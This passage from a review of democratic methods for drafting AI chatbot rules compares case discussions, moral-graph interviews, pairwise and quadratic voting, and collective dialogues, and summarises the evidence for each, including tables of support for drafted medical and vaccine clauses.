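| Participants | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Rules proposed | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Average entropy of the votes | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Entropy measures how evenly the votes split. It is 1 if half the voters support a rule and half oppose it, and 0 if they all vote the same way.

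In the first class, the group with case tools produced twice as many successful rules as the group without them. In the second, the two groups produced almost the same number, and their success rates differed mainly because the group without case tools proposed more rules that failed. There were only four groups, so a few persuasive students could account for much of the difference. The full website also included AI assistants, but students used them only 26 times.

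The rules themselves suggest that the students did not reach more agreement by making them blander. On programming, a group without case tools wrote that students should be allowed to use "specific AI tools" to fix coding errors, without naming any. The group with case tools allowed AI to write broad outlines of a program but not step-by-step outlines or detailed lines of code. Both instructors, who also co-authored the study, thought the rules written with case tools reflected particular uses more closely.

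Students from outside the classes rated both sets without knowing how each was produced, and Kuo and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sets' ratings. Some liked being able to look up whether a particular use was allowed. Others found the more detailed set too long to keep track of.

Discussing cases also didn't make students accept a burdensome rule. In the first class, the group with case tools voted 13 to 4 against having to submit links to their chatbot conversations, and a similar proposal failed in the other group. A milder rule passed 18 to 1. It let students use AI to understand the material if the work they submitted reflected their own analysis.

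The procedure took 45 minutes of class time and three further sessions, and the participants had a strong reason to care because they would have to follow the rules. Using it with CCAI's 1,000 participants would require about 50 groups of this size and some way to merge their sets of rules.

### Interviewing people about particular situations

Klingefjord and colleagues developed an interview method, Moral Graph Elicitation, that starts with a situation instead of a request for rules. Participants choose one of three messages to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do. GPT-4 then asks the participant what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant answers with a slogan, GPT-4 might ask about a time when they made a similar choice and what they paid attention to. It turns the answers into a "values card" that the participant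 can edit, with a title, a summary and a list of things to pay attention to.

The cards are meant to replace words such as "honesty" that people can endorse while meaning different things. Klingefjord and colleagues give three example cards that might all come from people who say they value honesty. The first is about matching the strength of a claim to the evidence, the second about choosing words carefully so that the other person can respond, and the third about speaking in line with one's authentic self. A grader could use the first to compare two answers about a disputed date. The third is harder to apply because it depends on the speaker noticing bodily sensations of "openness or constriction".

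Participants then judge which values should take priority. GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising a person in distress, and participants say whether the character became wiser. If most say yes, the software draws an arrow from the first value to the second. These arrows connect the values into a network called the moral graph. PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages, scores each value by the arrows leading to it, and an arrow counts for more if it comes from a high-scoring value. Unlike a single ranking of values such as honesty and kindness, a moral graph can give priority to different values in different contexts.

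Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 percent ended up with a card. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. When participants saw where their own value was on the graph, 89 percent thought its position was fair.

The researchers also ran two Polis conversations with similar samples, one repeating the CCAI exercise and the other using the question about abortion. Interview participants gave higher ratings on every question about legitimacy, including whether they trusted the process and whether the values they submitted expressed what they cared about. This is good evidence that people preferred the interviews, but it doesn't show that the cards were clearer than Polis statements, because people may enjoy a 15-minute conversation about their values whatever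 it produces.

The evidence on clarity is weaker. Klingefjord and colleagues compare two conversations with a parent whose child doesn't want to take Ritalin. In the first, GPT-4 chooses its replies using values cards, and in the second, Claude 2.1 picks a relevant principle from its constitution for each reply. The principles shown in the second conversation, including the rule against offering medical advice, come from Anthropic's own constitution, though Klingefjord and colleagues describe them as CCAI's. The conversations also use different models, so they are weak evidence of how values cards would compare with the public's principles.

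In another of their tests, participants were shown a mixture of cards and selected those that would be wise to apply in the situation they had chosen. They selected 38.2 percent of the cards written for that situation and 38.3 percent of those written for others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations, but platitudes would also carry over. The software had also chosen the cards for their similarity to the participant's own value, which would make the two percentages more alike.

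The stories themselves may also encourage agreement. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants only had to answer yes, no or not sure. Someone who tends to agree would say yes to most of them. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. An organizer could measure this effect by showing half the participants a story in which the character moves in the opposite direction. If most people in both halves said the character had become wiser, the arrow would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

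Each interview used about 35,000 tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, and these cost little compared with paying the participant. A more important limitation is that Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on a moral graph when they published the paper.

### Making participants choose

A simpler way to deal with truisms is to make people choose between two statements, as All Our Ideas does. Hardly anyone would vote against a rule that chatbots should ask for clarification, but many people would give it up to keep a rule against deception.

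CCAI's 275 statements form 37,675 possible pairs, but an organizer wouldn't need a vote on every pair. If participants had cast their 38,252 votes on pairs instead, each statement would have appeared about 278 times, because every vote covers two statements. That is enough for a rough ranking, although choosing between two statements would probably take longer than clicking "agree".

A ranking doesn't show whether people want even the top-ranked option, so the organizer would still need to ask about approval. A large group could also outvote a small one, and a separate ranking for each opinion group would show where that had happened.

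Asking participants to choose between pairs of statements tests how much they care about a statement, not how clear it is. "The AI should be honest" might well win most of its comparisons, as a general slogan did well in the OECD's education survey.

Organizers can also ask participants directly how much a rule matters. OpenAI did this with a scale from −10 to 10, but participants could give every criterion a 10. Quadratic voting prevents this by giving each person a fixed number of credits and requiring *n*² credits for *n* votes on the same item. With 100 credits, a participant could cast ten votes for one value or five votes for each of four.

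Inclusive AI, one of the ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023, tried both quadratic voting and ranking. Moats and Ganguly report that participants first discussed which values AI should follow in groups moderated by a chatbot, then voted on which to prioritize. The participants were people with disabilities in the United States and people from the Global South. The project found no significant difference between the two groups in satisfaction with the voting methods, but this doesn't show whether either method selected more useful values. If a participant spent every credit on fairness, a grader would know that fairness mattered to them but not what they meant by it.

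### Drafting rules from the pool and voting again

The CCAI team reworded the winning statements after the vote, so participants never voted on the final principles. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues also drafted rules from what participants had written, but asked the public to vote on the final text.

They ran their process three times in the United States to write guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. In each run, 250 to 300 people learned about the issue on Remesh, answered open questions and voted on each other's answers. Software estimated how many people in each demographic group would agree with each answer, then ranked each answer by its support in whichever group agreed with it least. GPT-4 summarized the top answers and typically wrote 30 to 40 policy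 clauses from them.

The software then scored each clause by how well a participant's answer justified it:

justification = entailment × agreement

Entailment measures, from 0 to 1, how far the clause follows from the answer. Agreement is the answer's support in the group that agreed least. In one example, the answer was that when users clearly intend to make a health decision using vaccine information, the AI should prioritize reputable sources and stress the importance of consulting a professional. The clause based on it was that the AI should provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. Entailment was 0.8 and agreement was 0.6, so the clause scored 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

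This formula can give vague clauses higher scores, because a clause that says less is easier to justify. "The AI should take care with health information" follows almost completely from the same answer. If its entailment were 1, it would score 0.60 and rank above the clause about links. The score also doesn't directly penalize GPT-4 for leaving things out, and the clause about links omitted both the condition and the advice to consult a professional. Even the examples of good clauses the researchers gave GPT-4 were fairly general, including one that began "Maintain the highest epistemic standards".

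People corrected some of this afterward. The facilitators chose 7 to 15 clauses, and experts suggested improvements. The draft on medical advice had referred to "trusted sources" without defining them, so doctors ranked the sources, from medical societies' guidelines at the top to individual doctors' opinions at the bottom. A second group of 250 to 300 people then commented on the revised policy, and another 1,000 voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

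Between 75 and 81 percent supported each complete policy, and support was at least 70 percent in every demographic group that Konya and colleagues examined. Support for individual clauses varied more.

| Policy | Clause | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Always suggest consulting a medical professional | 94% |
| Wars and conflicts | Don't produce material that mimics credible news or evidence | 91% |
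| Medical advice | Always say that the AI isn't a qualified medical professional | 81% |
| Wars and conflicts | Keep accounts of killing and torture factual, without horrific details | 76% |
| Vaccines | Follow the order of priority for medical sources | 73% |
| Medical advice | Follow the order of priority for medical sources | 64% |
| Medical advice | Answer general questions with research, not a diagnosis or treatment advice | 63% |

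Specific clauses could win broad support, as the one on imitation news did. But several that required a real choice, such as withholding a diagnosis, won only 60 to 75 percent support. None of the 11 medical clauses reached 85 percent, roughly what CCAI's cut-off required from each group when support was equal across groups. The comparison is loose because the questions and groups differed, but it suggests that organizers who want rules that settle such choices may need a lower threshold.

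The vote on the complete policy also avoids a weakness of CCAI, whose participants approved separate statements but never the list as a whole. But Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process offers no direct way to settle a question when the public is divided and someone must still decide. They also say that policies often need tighter wording than theirs for a developer to implement them directly. In 2023 they had no objective test of a policy's quality, but they suggested comparing how people interpret it in different cases. Konya later helped develop DELTA, which makes this comparison.

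Each run took about two weeks, and recruiting participants cost between $9,544 and $12,000. An organizer would also have to budget for staff and for Remesh.

### Selecting statements that represent different views

Group-aware consensus leaves out views that only one group supports. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* points out a different problem with ranking by total support. If 51 percent of participants agree with one set of statements and 49 percent with another, only the first set appears on the list. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions, have proposed rules that would include statements from both sets.

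*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* applies one such rule, justified representation, to choosing which online comments to highlight. Suppose a list has room for *k* statements, and a group of at least 1/*k* of the participants all agree with some statement. The rule requires that at least one person in the group agree with something on the list. With CCAI's 1,002 participants and 75 principles, 14 people would be enough to form such a group.

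The rule protects minorities, but a single truism can satisfy it. If everyone agrees that the AI should be honest, a list containing that statement gives every possible group something to agree with. The rule becomes more demanding if participants say how well a statement captures their view, not just whether they agree with it.

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) used a language model to turn people's written opinions into a short list of statements, and assigned each person the statement meant to represent them. Of 100 people in a validation survey, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A simpler baseline list received one of those two ratings from 78 people, so the more elaborate method added only a little.

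Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, compared a social-choice method with Polis in a randomized trial. A nationally representative sample judged how well summaries of an online discussion represented their concerns, and the social-choice method consistently did better than Polis. The trial also included a third method, designed to avoid putting contradictory comments in the same point of view. Venkat cautions that adapting the social-choice method to real conversations will take more theoretical work.

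Someone can feel that a platitude captures their view very well, so feeling represented doesn't require a specific statement. The trial is evidence about whose opinions reach the organizer, which is valuable if a legislator will read the summary and negotiate over it. In a constitution, representation can create new conflicts. For example, CCAI's seeds on individual liberty and the common good might both have entered a representative list. A grader that drew one principle at random for each comparison would then have sometimes favored liberty and sometimes the common good, and the developer would still have needed a rule for choosing between them.

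### Letting groups veto what they like least

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, look for a single statement that no sufficiently large group has good reason to reject. They start from the proportional veto core, an idea from the early 1980s that gives every group of participants a veto in proportion to its size. Any set of people who share the relevant preferences counts as a group, even if software hasn't clustered them together.

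A group can block a statement if all its members prefer the same large set of alternatives. The more people in the group, the fewer alternatives it needs:

share of statements preferred > 1 − (group's share of participants) + ε

The extra term ε (epsilon) makes blocking harder, and a statement that no group can block even with a smaller ε is better common ground. Suppose there are ten equally weighted statements and ε is 0. A group with 30 percent of the participants can block a statement if its members all prefer the same eight others to it. All the participants can block a statement if they all prefer even one other to it.

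Platitudes fare worse under this method than under group-aware consensus because all the participants together can block a statement. Even a statement that everyone accepts can lose if everyone would prefer a more useful one.

The result depends heavily on the pool, however, because even a small group can veto a specific statement when the rest are generalities. If 99 of 100 statements are platitudes and the last is a precise rule, 2 percent of participants could block the rule when ε is 0, if they all preferred every platitude to it. With an ε of 0.1, the group would need to exceed 11 percent. Chooi and colleagues stress that organizers must choose the source of statements carefully, because it determines how much influence each group has.

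Their procedure for finding a suitable statement draws a sample of statements, has a randomly chosen participant remove their least favorite, and repeats the removal with new participants until one statement remains. For the mathematical guarantee to hold with an ε of 0.1 and a 95 percent chance of success, their formula calls for about 10,800 statements, too many for anyone to pick a least favorite from. Asking people to compare two statements at a time would make each question easy but would take about 58 million comparisons.

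Smaller samples may work well in practice. Chooi and colleagues tested the method on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, and it found statements that survived with a small ε. Some standard voting rules could choose much worse ones. Language models asked to write a common-ground statement also did well, unless they were poorly matched to the population. Nobody yet knows whether real participants would give the same results. The procedure selects only one statement at a time, so an organizer would have to repeat it for each subject in a constitution.

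### Using the pool to set an agenda

A vague statement does less harm if people use it only to decide what to discuss next, as in vTaiwan's negotiations. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues write in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) that platforms such as Polis typically play a similar role in formal decisions. Organizers combine them with stakeholder meetings or a citizens' assembly, in which a selected group of residents deliberates on behalf of the public.

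The Recursive Public project, run by vTaiwan and the research institute Chatham House, applied this approach to AI. According to Moats and Ganguly, it used AI to cluster participants' statements over several rounds of dialogue, so that each round could inform the next. For an organizer setting an agenda, the 82 statements without firm consensus may be more useful than the 307 with it, because they show what people have yet to settle.

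Using the statement pool to set an agenda reverses the purpose of a bridging filter. An organizer would keep CCAI's two seed statements on liberty and the common good, and ask a smaller group what a chatbot should do in specific cases where the two conflict. Broad statements would still be useful for identifying subjects to discuss. For instance, the three CCAI statements on disability could have led to a session in which blind and dyslexic users compared a chatbot's answers.

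The evidence for this design comes from individual cases, not from trials that compare it with a direct vote. The design also gives negotiators or assembly members much of the power to decide what the public meant. Konya and colleagues estimate that a citizens' assembly can take months and cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. The online stage is also laborious. Goldberg and colleagues say that a thorough analysis of one dialogue usually takes dozens of hours, and that institutions too often treat these exercises as one-off experiments.

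### Public input on AI in 2025 and 2026

Some recent exercises still use Polis in its familiar form. Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) describes one held among attendees at a conference in Oxford. The 61 participants could submit their own statements, and they cast 551 votes on a pool of 20. Polis found three opinion groups and broad agreement on 14 of the statements.

Two statements from that pool show how agreement can fall sharply when a proposal specifies who must act. Seventy-nine percent agreed that workers who lose their jobs because of AI should get real help finding new work. Only 43 percent agreed, and 43 percent disagreed, with a similar statement that would have barred companies from replacing workers with AI unless they helped those workers find new roles. Support for it in the three groups ranged from 6 to 86 percent. The second statement is both more specific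 and more demanding, so either difference could explain the split.

Other specific demands also drew strong support. Ninety-seven percent wanted government services to keep a human whom the public can always contact, however much of the work AI does. An official could check whether a benefits office met that standard. But the participants had chosen to attend a conference on civic AI, and they cast only about nine votes each. The smallest opinion group had eight members, so one person's vote could change its result by more than 12 percentage points.

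In 2025, OpenAI started with people's rankings of chatbot answers and used them to derive proposed changes to its Model Spec. Because participants compare answers that differ, this method avoids rules that never affect an answer. It also shows what people choose when helpfulness and caution conflict in a particular conversation.

However, choosing the prompts gives the organizer a new way to limit what the public can say. If no prompt involves a user with a disability, participants have little reason to mention disability, a subject that CCAI's participants did raise. A pool of participant-written statements is better at finding such omissions. An organizer could use the pool to choose the subjects, then write several prompts on each and have participants judge the answers.

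### Which remedy fits which fault

The evidence in this table is about the rules or participants' opinions of them, because none of these studies trained two models on rules from different procedures and compared how the models behaved.

| Fault | Possible remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Readers interpret the rule differently | Write and revise rules while voting on cases | Kuo and colleagues found more agreement in two classes, but outside raters saw no significant difference |
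| Nobody would oppose the rule | Make participants choose between statements or spend a limited number of votes | All Our Ideas produced some specific winners, but also general ones |
| The rule seldom separates likely answers | Ask participants to judge answers to real prompts | OpenAI has used this method, but nobody has compared it with Polis on the same subject |
| The rule doesn't say what to give up | Ask which value should take priority in a particular situation | Klingefjord and colleagues built a ranking with 500 people, but GPT-4's stories may have influenced it |
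| Rewording changes what people approved | Hold another vote on the final text | Konya and colleagues found 75 to 81 percent support for three complete policies |
| The list leaves out a large minority's views | Select statements for representation | In a randomized trial by Venkat, people felt better represented than by Polis's summary |
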